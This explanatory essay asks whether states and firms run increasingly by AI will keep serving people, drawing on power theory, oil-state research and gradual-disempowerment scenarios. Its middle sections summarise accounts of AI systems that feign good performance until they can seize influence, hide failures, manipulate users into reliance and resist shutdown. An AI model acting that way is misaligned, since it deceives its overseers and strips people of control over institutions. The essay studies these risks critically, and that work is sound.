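# Should AI-driven institutions serve human ends? Power structures that no longer centre on people

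## What would it mean for a power structure to stop being human-centric?

States, markets and large firms are power structures, which are lasting arrangements that determine who can direct resources and other agents. People have always run these structures, which have also always needed large numbers of people to do the work, pay taxes and go along with decisions. As artificial intelligence (AI) systems do more of that work and prepare more of those decisions, it becomes an open question whether these structures will still centre on people, and whether they should.

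A city's public procurement office buys its buses, school meals and road repairs. In a hypothetical office of this kind, one AI system scores companies' bids, another awards the contracts and a third audits the awards. A human director heads the office and signs whatever contracts the systems award. In reality, Albania has already put an AI system nominally in charge of public tenders.

### Control, dependence and ends

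Asking whether this office is still human-centric could be a question about control, dependence or ends. Control is whether people can set the office's aims, overrule an award or change its rules. Dependence is how far the office needs people's work, taxes, purchases or compliance in order to function. Ends are the interests that its decisions in fact promote. A fully human-centric office is controlled by people, depends on them and promotes their interests. These three tend to go together in ordinary offices, so they are easy to treat as one, but an office can lose any one of them and keep the other two.

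Suppose the director has full control of the AI systems and uses them to steer contracts to his brother-in-law. A human controls the office, but it serves no citizen outside his family. Now suppose instead that nobody can overrule the systems, because the director long ago lost track of how they work. The systems happen to work very well, so honest bids win and the buses cost less than before. The office then serves its citizens without human control, at least for as long as the systems keep working this way.

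A stranger case is an office that employs no one below the director and whose software still carries out his every instruction. He remains in control but hardly depends on other people. Others may still have lost influence, because a director who wanted to rig a tender in the old office needed clerks to help him, and a clerk could refuse, stall or call a newspaper. His dependence on them gave many people a small, informal say in what the office did. We can know who controls the new office without knowing whether anyone still has that kind of say.

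### Agents, principals and alignment

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy market democracies.) An AI agent is an AI system that can act as well as answer. Given a goal, it plans and carries out a series of steps, such as searching files, writing to bidders and paying an invoice, with little or no human approval. Its principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. It matters a good deal whether the principal of the system that awards the contracts is the director, the city council or the residents.

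An AI system is aligned when it does what its principal wants. This is hard to achieve because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour rule by rule. They train it with an automatic process that adjusts a vast number of internal settings until the outputs score well on some measure, and the system may end up pursuing that measure instead of what the developers intended. For example, a system trained to secure low prices at signing could learn to favour companies that bid low and renegotiate later.

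People also speak of aligned institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, whether the system is a piece of software or a national economy. It does not claim that aligned institutions are ethical or just. Software and the institution using it can easily differ in alignment. In the brother-in-law's office, the software is perfectly aligned with its principal, but the office is badly misaligned with the city.

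### What counts as power

Saying who controls the office requires an account of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep right has no power over them, since they would keep right anyway, but a policeman who turns traffic that would have gone straight does. Dahl measured the amount of power as the probability that B does the thing when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not act. If a student would read a certain book over the holidays with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.99 once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power in this matter is 0.98.

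By this measure, a job title can overstate a person's power. Dahl imagined a company whose president announces policies and is obeyed at once, until an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every policy to him first. A director who signs every award that the software proposes is in much the same position as that president. It is less clear whether the software then has power in Dahl's sense, because he limited the relation to people and to human bodies such as offices and governments. But he did so mainly to keep the task manageable, and his measure does not require A to be a person or to intend the result. Dahl even allowed for "negative power", as when a father's requests that his son mow the lawn reliably send the son off swimming.

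Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* sets beside Dahl's, is stricter. Weber defined power as the chance to realise one's own will, even against resistance. To apply his definition to an AI system, we would first have to settle whether the system has a will. Dahl's definition only requires comparing what people do with the system and without it. That seems the more useful test for an institution, because the effects come long before any agreement about machine minds.

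In the early 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl had overlooked the power people exercise by keeping matters from coming up for decision. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized the pair for not distinguishing covert control by particular people from a general bias in a community's values and procedures, which may exist without anyone directing it. An AI system can easily produce this kind of bias. If a city's procurement software scores bus suppliers only on price and delivery date, the director is never shown a small firm's excellent repair record or asked whether the city needs new buses at all.

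Steven Lukes added the shaping of wants: one can influence people's beliefs and preferences until they suit one's own interests. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes up the idea and points out that AI systems could steer a civilisation indirectly in this way. A weaker relative of it needs no change in what anybody wants. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only talk. Write ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. From one round to the next it changes by

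ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ), so with η at 0.2 and δ at 0.05 the person ends up following the advice four-fifths of the time. Oberman's illustration is driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone.

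Oberman then proves that an adviser whose only reward is the person's approval in each round can do best by building up reliance, if later rounds count for enough. In one worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance when there are sixteen rounds but not when there are fifteen. These are theorems about a deliberately simple model, with no data on real users. Still, the adviser in the model needs no wish for influence to build reliance, only a reward for approval and a long enough relationship.

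So an AI system could exercise power in Dahl's sense, and bias an agenda, without intending anything. It is harder to say whether it could exercise power by shaping what people want. A system that learns from people's approval might well change their tastes as a by-product. But if power of Lukes's kind means bringing others into line with one's own interests, a system without interests cannot have it. The firm that runs the system would benefit, or possibly nobody would.

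*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on how the systems function and takes no position on whether they are conscious or are persons. Systems that screen job applicants or decide on loans with minimal human involvement have effects like those of organised institutions, not only on money but also on what people know and which stories they hear. The argument is persuasive about these effects but less so about whose power is being exercised. A bank that understands its loan system and can readily retrain it is exercising its own power through a tool. "Actor" becomes the better word for the system only as the bank loses that understanding and control.

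### "Human-centric" in law and policy

Official texts apply the word "human-centric" to technology, whereas the procurement example applied it to an institution. Article 1 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left that sentence unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows only one change to the article, which extends support for innovation to somewhat larger companies. Article 1 does not define "human-centric". The closest thing to a definition is in the Act's preamble, where *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* (ai-act-law.eu) states that AI should be "a tool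 for people" and that its final purpose should be to increase human well-being.

The OECD recommendation, last revised in May 2024, is more specific. It calls on those who develop and operate AI to respect "human-centred values", including freedom, dignity, equality, individual autonomy and labour rights, and to provide for human agency and oversight. People should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm. The recommendation aims for good outcomes "for people and the planet", so even this human-centred text is not concerned only with people's interests.

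Under the distinction above, "a tool for people" and the power to override concern control, and well-being concerns ends. None of these provisions concerns dependence, because none requires an institution to keep needing people. The OECD advises governments to prepare for changes in the labour market, but that advice is about helping workers through a transition. A procurement office with no staff could satisfy every one of these provisions.

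Another complaint concerns who counts as "the human". In *On centring the human*, the artist and writer Xonorika Kira (2026) argues that the supposedly universal human has historically meant someone rational, productive and self-contained, and that white supremacy, patriarchy and ableism shaped this idea. Centring "the human" in AI therefore often ends up centring that one kind of person. Kira also acknowledges why the phrase appeals to people who see automation spreading into work and creativity, and calls their fears real. Kira's historical argument is broad and does not examine particular laws, and the OECD's list of values does include non-discrimination and equality. But a list of values cannot determine whose bids a scoring system marks down. The complaint also applies to institutions without software, since many governments staffed entirely by humans have served a minority of the people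 under them. Asking whether people control an institution, or whether it serves them, is therefore incomplete without asking which people.

### Does AI gaining power mean people losing it?

Asking "which people" also separates this subject from the related worry of power concentration, in which a small group of humans gains control over everyone else, perhaps because AI systems do the work that once required soldiers and officials. In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems seize power and no human remains in charge. People could also lose control of institutions without anyone seizing it, by handing over one task or decision after another. In the procurement office, the mayor might use the software to reward loyal firms, the software might lock the director out, or the director might overrule it a little less each year until nobody remembers how to.

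A gain in power for AI systems is not necessarily a loss for people. Bales shows that inferring one from the other confuses power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, with power-over, the ability to direct somebody else. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to: money and technology help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. But one party can gain power-to without reducing another's. When a researcher cures cancer, for example, the researcher grows rich and patients gain years in which to do things. Even power-over need not disempower anyone, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their benefit.

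The argument that powerful AI would leave people powerless needs further premises, which Bales sets out. AI systems might take power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. This makes sense only in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where the systems are strong enough to dominate people but weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. AI systems might instead take the land, energy and materials that people live on. This could happen however weak people had become, but it is likely mainly if some systems have goals with no natural limit in time or scale. Bales considers the existing arguments for these premises speculative and the question unsettled.

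That seems right about takeover by ambitious systems. But Bales acknowledges that many systems with modest goals might together produce the same result, and he sets that possibility aside because it needs its own paper. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a similar possibility, and their argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the outcome would be depends on what people lose. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good deal of wealth but have less and less influence over what happens. They might live on dividends, state transfers or a basic income in a booming economy, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions. Strong growth figures could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though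 the economy is rich by standard measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or the supply chains that feed and house people might decay because little of the economy's money still depends on them.

In the relative case, power structures no longer depend on people and people are losing control of them, but the economy still serves people's interests tolerably well. In the absolute case, it no longer serves them even that well. Bales similarly distinguishes "incapacitation", the loss of the ability to build a decent life, from "disenfranchisement", humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. He describes a future in which people keep the Earth and flourish, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy as they see fit.

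Writers disagree about whether that future would be a misfortune. Kulveit and colleagues regard even comfortable relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses. Bales is less sure that the galactic case counts as disempowerment. He thinks this depends partly on whether what the AI systems build there is morally worth having.

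## Why have institutions served human interests so far?

Most people in rich democracies can send their children to school, get paid on time and take a complaint to court. Part of the reason may be that states and firms need people, which has given them a motive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If this dependence thesis is right, AI systems that make people less necessary would weaken one of the reasons institutions serve human interests.

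### What institutions need people for

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' dependence on people may matter more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need most people to pay taxes willingly, because forcing everyone would cost too much. Even totalitarian governments need soldiers, officials and secret police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

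Companies need customers too. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and labour's share of GDP at around 60%, a level they describe as stable for over a century. Both figures come from 2024 data sets. They show how much people spend and earn, but they are weaker evidence of bargaining power. If people spend more than they earn from work, some of the spending must come from profits, pensions, benefits or borrowing. The 70% includes groceries bought by retired shareholders as well as by nurses. So people could remain consumers after they stopped being workers, as long as somebody had a reason to keep paying them.

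Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. They claim only that there were limits, because a system that depended on humans eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. They argue similarly that an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them.

### War, taxes and representation

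The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known historical version of the argument in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers were often at war, and war grew more expensive as armies grew larger. Rulers therefore needed money and men from their subjects, who could hide their wealth, riot or refuse to serve. Taking everything by force was slow and costly, so rulers bargained. They conceded assemblies, courts and legal protections in return for taxes, and when they began to conscript ordinary men in large numbers, they had to bargain with them too. Few of these rulers wanted representative government, which was largely a by-product of paying for wars.

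Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to schooling. Even an autocracy has a reason to educate its people if it needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Tilly also described places where the same need produced a much worse bargain. Russia had few rich cities to tax, so its rulers relied on landlords, who bound peasants to the land and took soldiers and revenue from them for the state. The tsar needed his peasants at least as much as an English king needed his taxpayers, but English taxpayers could refuse the king money through parliament, and the peasants had nothing comparable.

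The link between taxes and representation may not hold outside Europe either. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that the government account for how it used their money. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

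### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory turns the thesis into a model. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) restates its assumptions. The theory assumes that a leader wants first to stay in office and then to control as much money as possible. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It might be half the population in a democracy and a handful of generals in a dictatorship.

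The leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or licences, which only the coalition receives, or with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone receives. Each member of the coalition has to be given private goods, so their total cost rises as the coalition grows, while the cost of clean water stays the same.

Suppose a ruler of 1,000 people has a budget of 100. It buys either private payments of 100/W to each supporter or a public good worth 3 to every resident. Supporters prefer the public good when

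3 > 100/W, that is, when W is greater than about 33.

Suppose the ruler needs 50 supporters, mostly police commanders and heads of government offices. Private payments would give them 2 each, while the public good is worth 3 to every resident. The supporters therefore prefer the public good, and the other 950 residents get it too. If AI systems then take over the police work and the offices, the ruler needs only five supporters. Private payments are now worth 20 to each of them, so the ruler switches to payments, although he and his supporters want the same things as before. The other 995 residents get nothing, and the total benefit falls from 3,000 to 100.

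A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal. Supporters who help a challenger into power cannot be sure that he will keep them, because he will later choose his own favourites. In the model, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being chosen, where S is the size of the selectorate. If all 1,000 residents belong to it, that chance is 5% when W is 50 and 0.5% when W is 5. Supporters with so much to lose by defecting will stay for less than the full 100, and the ruler can keep the difference.

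The example assumes that police and officials keep the ruler in power. In a working democracy, the voting rules determine W, so automating the tax office doesn't change it. The danger there is that a leader who loses an election could stay in office without the cooperation of the many officers and clerks this has usually required. In the example, W might not fall to five, because the engineers who maintain the AI systems might become essential supporters.

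The 2003 book reported that, in real-world data, coalition size predicted a wide range of outcomes better than democracy did. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in the statistics. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them explains outcomes such as longer lives. The book controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict, which attributed any effect the two shared to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, 33 of 70 reported effects lost their statistical significance or changed sign. The book had also linked the largest coalitions to almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large.

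The theorists accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts public goods. The logic of the example doesn't depend on who is right. But the evidence that real rulers follow this logic, and that coalition size rather than something else explains why democracies govern better, is much weaker than it appeared in the book.

### States that live on oil

A more direct test is to look at states that already need their citizens less. A rentier state gets much of its income from foreign payments for something like oil, which few of its people help to produce. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, government revenue is

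R + N × r × f(g),

where N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces when the government provides public goods g. R is income that arrives whether or not citizens cooperate. Free speech and a free press make people more productive, but they also help people organise a revolt. A ruler with a large R can afford to suppress them and lose the taxes.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, using an index of civil liberties, radio ownership, strikes and open public accounts. In countries with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil income or foreign aid worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. They found no significant effect where coalitions were large. They concede that their measure of unrest, which counts events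 such as riots and strikes, is primitive.

Ross had already looked for an effect on democracy itself, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's score on a 0–10 democracy scale with its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and previous score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the dependence thesis well, because farming employs far more people for the same export income and less of the money goes straight to the government.

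Ross also tested why oil had this effect. When he added taxes on people and companies to his model, the oil effect shrank by 17%, which suggests that low taxes explain part of it. But the effect of taxes on democracy faded within two or three years, and he described all his tests of causes as suggestive.

The main weakness of Ross's study is that it largely compares countries with one another, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in much more than oil. In a footnote, Ross reports that the oil effect was no longer significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times.

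Haber and Menaldo (2007) based their study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, on that kind of comparison. They followed ten major exporters of oil or minerals from before their booms, in some cases from the early nineteenth century, and measured the share of each government's revenue that came from the resource. They also compared exporters with similar countries that had little or no oil. For example, they matched Venezuela with Colombia, which was also poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. They found no effect on democracy in either direction. Their final article, published in 2011 with data for 1800 to 2006, reached the same conclusion.

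The 2007 study had to leave out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were already major producers when they became independent and so had no earlier period to compare. Those are two of the states where one would most expect an effect. However, Haber and Menaldo got similar results from a worldwide sample covering 1961 to 2000.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data from the 2011 article and found that both sides were partly right. Oil made little difference to democracy before the 1970s and a large difference after about 1980. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the industry and its profits. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more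 than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross set a higher threshold for oil income. The result held when they used fixed effects.

They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for treating oil states that had become somewhat more democratic as evidence against a resource curse, even though countries without much oil had democratised further and faster over the same period.

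Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, mainly because their account explains the timing. A government still depends on its taxpayers if a foreign company takes the oil profits. Still, democracy was spreading through much of the world in those decades, and oil states may have stayed autocratic partly because of other traits they shared. The finding also covers only autocracies that stay autocratic, and does not show that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships, as the phrase "resource curse" might suggest. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats often struggle with violent challenges but easily suppress other pressure for change.

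Resource-rich states differ in how well they look after their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's ruler a reason to spend on his people. A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes can therefore still have a reason to look after them if he fears they will revolt.

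### Why Norway did not go the same way

Norway is a counterexample. Its fuel exports exceeded 13% of GDP in 1995, yet it remained a democracy and put its oil wealth into a public fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with capable, mostly honest officials and an active press when it found oil.

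Ross's model also predicts that oil will harm democracy less in rich countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points. At an average income of $8,000, the same field would lower it by only 0.16.

Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income that citizens did not earn. But it is weak evidence about a state that hardly needs anyone, because Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to teach, police and collect taxes.

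### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine extend the argument about oil to AI. They define the intelligence curse as the loss of incentive to invest in people once powerful organisations can use AI to do the work instead. A government that taxes workers gains when it builds schools, but one that taxes AI companies gains more from power stations and data centres. Drago and Laine accept that parents will always want human teachers, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

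They expect the curse to be stronger than its oil version. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, but AI systems might eventually do that work too. Oil also runs out, which gives a country like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries. And a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might no longer have to worry about the kind of revolt that Oman's ruler feared.

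They also suggest a way to tell whether the curse has begun. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. A rise towards the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) would be a warning sign.

If factories and data centres can produce almost everything without workers, even a fairly equal society would have less power over its institutions. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, stresses that inequality between people is therefore not the main concern.

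The incentive Drago and Laine describe is real, but the oil evidence supports only part of their case. Every oil state in these studies still relied on human soldiers and officials, so the studies can show what happens when a government needs its people less for revenue, but not what happens when it also stops needing them to stay in power. That could be far worse, as Drago and Laine expect, but there is no evidence yet from any country. Their prediction also depends on how much institutions do for people without expecting a return.

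### What dependence does not explain

States already spend a lot on people who have little bargaining power. The dependence thesis explains some of this spending, because pensioners vote and most children will grow up to work. It explains less well why many states pay for the care of people with severe lifelong disabilities, many of whom will never hold a job or serve in an army.

Kinship is much of the reason states look after people they don't need. A government that abandoned disabled people would have to face their parents and siblings, whose work and taxes it depends on. But if the state stopped needing these relatives too, they would have less power to protect anyone, even though they would care just as much.

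Slavery is a more serious problem for the thesis. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people for nearly all their labour, which gave the owners a reason to chain them and hunt down those who fled. Being useful protects people only if they can withhold what makes them useful. Bales raises a similar worry, that AI systems might dominate people to use their labour.

It also matters what a ruler needs people for. King Leopold II depended on Congolese labourers for his income from the Congo, but they had no hold on his power there because he stayed in control through a small armed force, the Force Publique. In Belgium, he had to work with a parliament. The claim that institutions need people misses this difference, which selectorate theory captures. Although an owner with good machines has no reason to feed people, he also has no reason to enslave them, so becoming less useful is not always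 a loss.

Norms can make people give up an advantage they could have kept. The British Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, even though planters still valued the labour enough to demand compensation for losing it. Revolts by enslaved people played a part, but so did a mass campaign by people with no money at stake.

Even a weak concern for others can lead a ruler's supporters to favour the public good. In the worked example, a supporter in the coalition of five gets 3 instead of 20 if the ruler buys the public good, a loss of 17. The other 995 residents gain 2,985 in total. If he values a stranger's gain at one hundredth of his own, their gain is worth about 30 to him, so he would choose the public good. The record of Equatorial Guinea suggests that some ruling circles value strangers' gains at less than one hundredth of their own.

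Law can protect people even after they lose their bargaining power. A pension guaranteed by law stays in force until someone repeals it, and a court can order the government to pay a claimant who has no influence. But law has also depended on people, since human judges interpret it and human officials carry out the judgments. No state has ever run without large numbers of people, so nobody has seen how well norms and law protect people when the state does not need their work.

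## How could people lose influence without any AI seizing power?

People could lose influence because replacing them with AI saves money. A company that gives a job to a cheaper AI system can undercut its rivals, and a ministry that does the same can cut its spending. Neither has to intend for people to lose influence. But after enough of these decisions, companies and governments might need so few people that they could safely ignore the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

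### Earlier versions of the idea

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He pointed out that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Software can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works. It can't learn in the same way whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

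In the first half of Christiano's story, institutions use AI systems to pursue goals they can measure, such as higher profits for companies and fewer complaints for police forces. For a while this goes well, and people get richer. When a measure goes wrong, say because officers are discouraging complaints instead of preventing crime, people notice and fix it. But the systems eventually grow too complicated for people to fix, so people leave that to other AI systems, which also pursue something measurable. In the end the police keep complaints down by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens. Investors still own profitable companies, but when they try to use their money to change the world, their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded. Countries that try to slow this process fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

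In the second half, some AI systems do seek influence. Training rewards good performance, so a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well until it no longer needs to. Such systems might turn on people during a war or a major cyberattack, when human institutions could not recover from many failures at once. This scenario is closer to a takeover, so the first half is the one that anticipates gradual disempowerment. Christiano expected both problems only if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people want.

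The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that recommends business decisions to managers. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and let it do so, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they close deals faster. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years the companies have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

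The companies' goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to convince a court that they are harming anyone. The companies switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine, and even their own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people are sure, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air, which people need and machines don't.

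Critch retold the story in two other ways. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the other, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, until stricter countries give in or fall behind. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce drives each of them. Critch compared this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Correcting a single company or AI system might similarly change little.

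The ending of Critch's scenario is its weakest part. Critch explains it by saying that developers trained the software to be productive and nobody can read its true aims. But shareholders need farmland and oxygen too, and it is unclear why none of them would keep a company that works for them. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later personal estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040.

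### From stories to an argument

Kulveit and colleagues wanted an argument that didn't depend on which jobs AI replaced first. They start by claiming that economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want. This happens partly because people influence institutions openly, for example by voting and boycotting, and partly because institutions need people.

AI systems could weaken both kinds of influence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI systems can do that too, workers may have no better job to move into. Institutions would then need people less, so strikes would achieve little. Boycotts would achieve even less, because people without wages have little spending to withhold.

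AI systems could also make existing bad incentives more damaging. Website operators already test many versions of their content to find the one that keeps people looking longest. Better AI systems would make them better at this, whether or not it is good for users.

In this argument, economies, states and cultures affect one another, so people who lose influence over one could also lose it over the others. Losing influence over all three could result in absolute disempowerment.

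### Why each replacement would look sensible

A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers that run it, whereas a new accountant takes years to train. A firm that employs an accountant must also pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules, none of which apply to software. Students and firms that expect machines to take over accounting have less reason to invest in accounting training, which makes that outcome more likely.

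In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use AI assistants, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete first with teams made up of a human and an AI assistant, rather than with AI systems working alone. If those teams win because they are faster or cheaper, but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence over an industry while keeping their jobs in it.

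Governments would have similar reasons to rely on AI. A state that relies on human soldiers and planners might fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, refuse orders or build a following of their own, as officials sometimes do. Elections could continue much as before, but politicians might ask AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what existing law means. The people reviewing the answers might need AI's help to understand them.

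In culture, much of AI's appeal is personal. An AI companion can offer something like unlimited patience at any hour, which few friends can. Once a person's friends, news and entertainment all come through AI systems, avoiding those systems means missing out. Some ideas might then spread because machines reproduce them easily. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. They posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and developers trained later models on text that included them. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour even in another company's model. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because machines could imitate it easily.

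Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as well as limit it. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar reason to oppose regulation, and more money would make them better at it. A state that supported everyone who had lost their wages would also gain power over them.

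### Which steps have evidence

Good evidence shows that companies copy cheaper methods from their rivals and that industries use money to influence politics. But the argument also depends on a forecast that AI systems will do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people. The claim that institutions will serve people worse once they need them less relies heavily on an imperfect analogy with oil states. The links between economy, state and culture can also correct a problem instead of spreading it, as eventually happened with tobacco in many countries.

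Culture has no equivalent of the oil states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures have little influence in the states around them. This shows how a culture can be both lively and marginal, but it is a poor guide to how that might happen gradually, because settlers took much of the land by force.

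Simulations can't supply the missing evidence. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models how institutions lose the human capacity, C, to challenge AI systems' decisions:

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α).

D is the share of decisions that AI systems make without human deliberation, δ is how fast those decisions erode the capacity, and α is the further loss in any year when people don't use it. The capacity falls past the point of no return in 40 to 50 years with low values of δ and α, 15 to 20 years with middle values, and 8 to 12 years with high values, so the timeline depends heavily on the chosen parameters.

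The equation guarantees the same endpoint whenever AI systems keep making some of the decisions, because nothing on its right-hand side can make C grow. Sahoo treats the identical endpoint as a sign that the result is robust, but a model in which a government could retrain its staff might end differently. The paper's one historical check, on the US federal budget, puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and also at about 86% of all federal spending. Both figures can't be right, because the government spent trillions that year.

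### A calculation with two growth rates

The economic part of the argument is easier to examine with invented numbers. Suppose that people effectively direct assets worth 80, while AI systems run assets worth 20 without any effective human say. The human-directed assets grow at 5% a year and the others at 12%. After t years they are worth 80 × 1.05^t and 20 × 1.12^t, which are equal when

(1.12 ÷ 1.05)^t = 4, so t = ln 4 ÷ ln(1.12 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 21.5.

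The shares therefore cross after about 21 years. After 30 years, people direct 346 of the total 945, or about 37%. They are also more than four times richer than at the start, so many might not feel they had lost anything.

The result rests wholly on the gap between the growth rates. Here the AI-run assets always grow at 12%, and only the growth of the human-directed assets changes:

| Yearly growth of human-directed assets | Years until the shares cross | Human share after 30 years |
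|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 37% |
| 9% | 51 | 64% |
| 11% | 155 | 75% |
| 12% | never | 80% |

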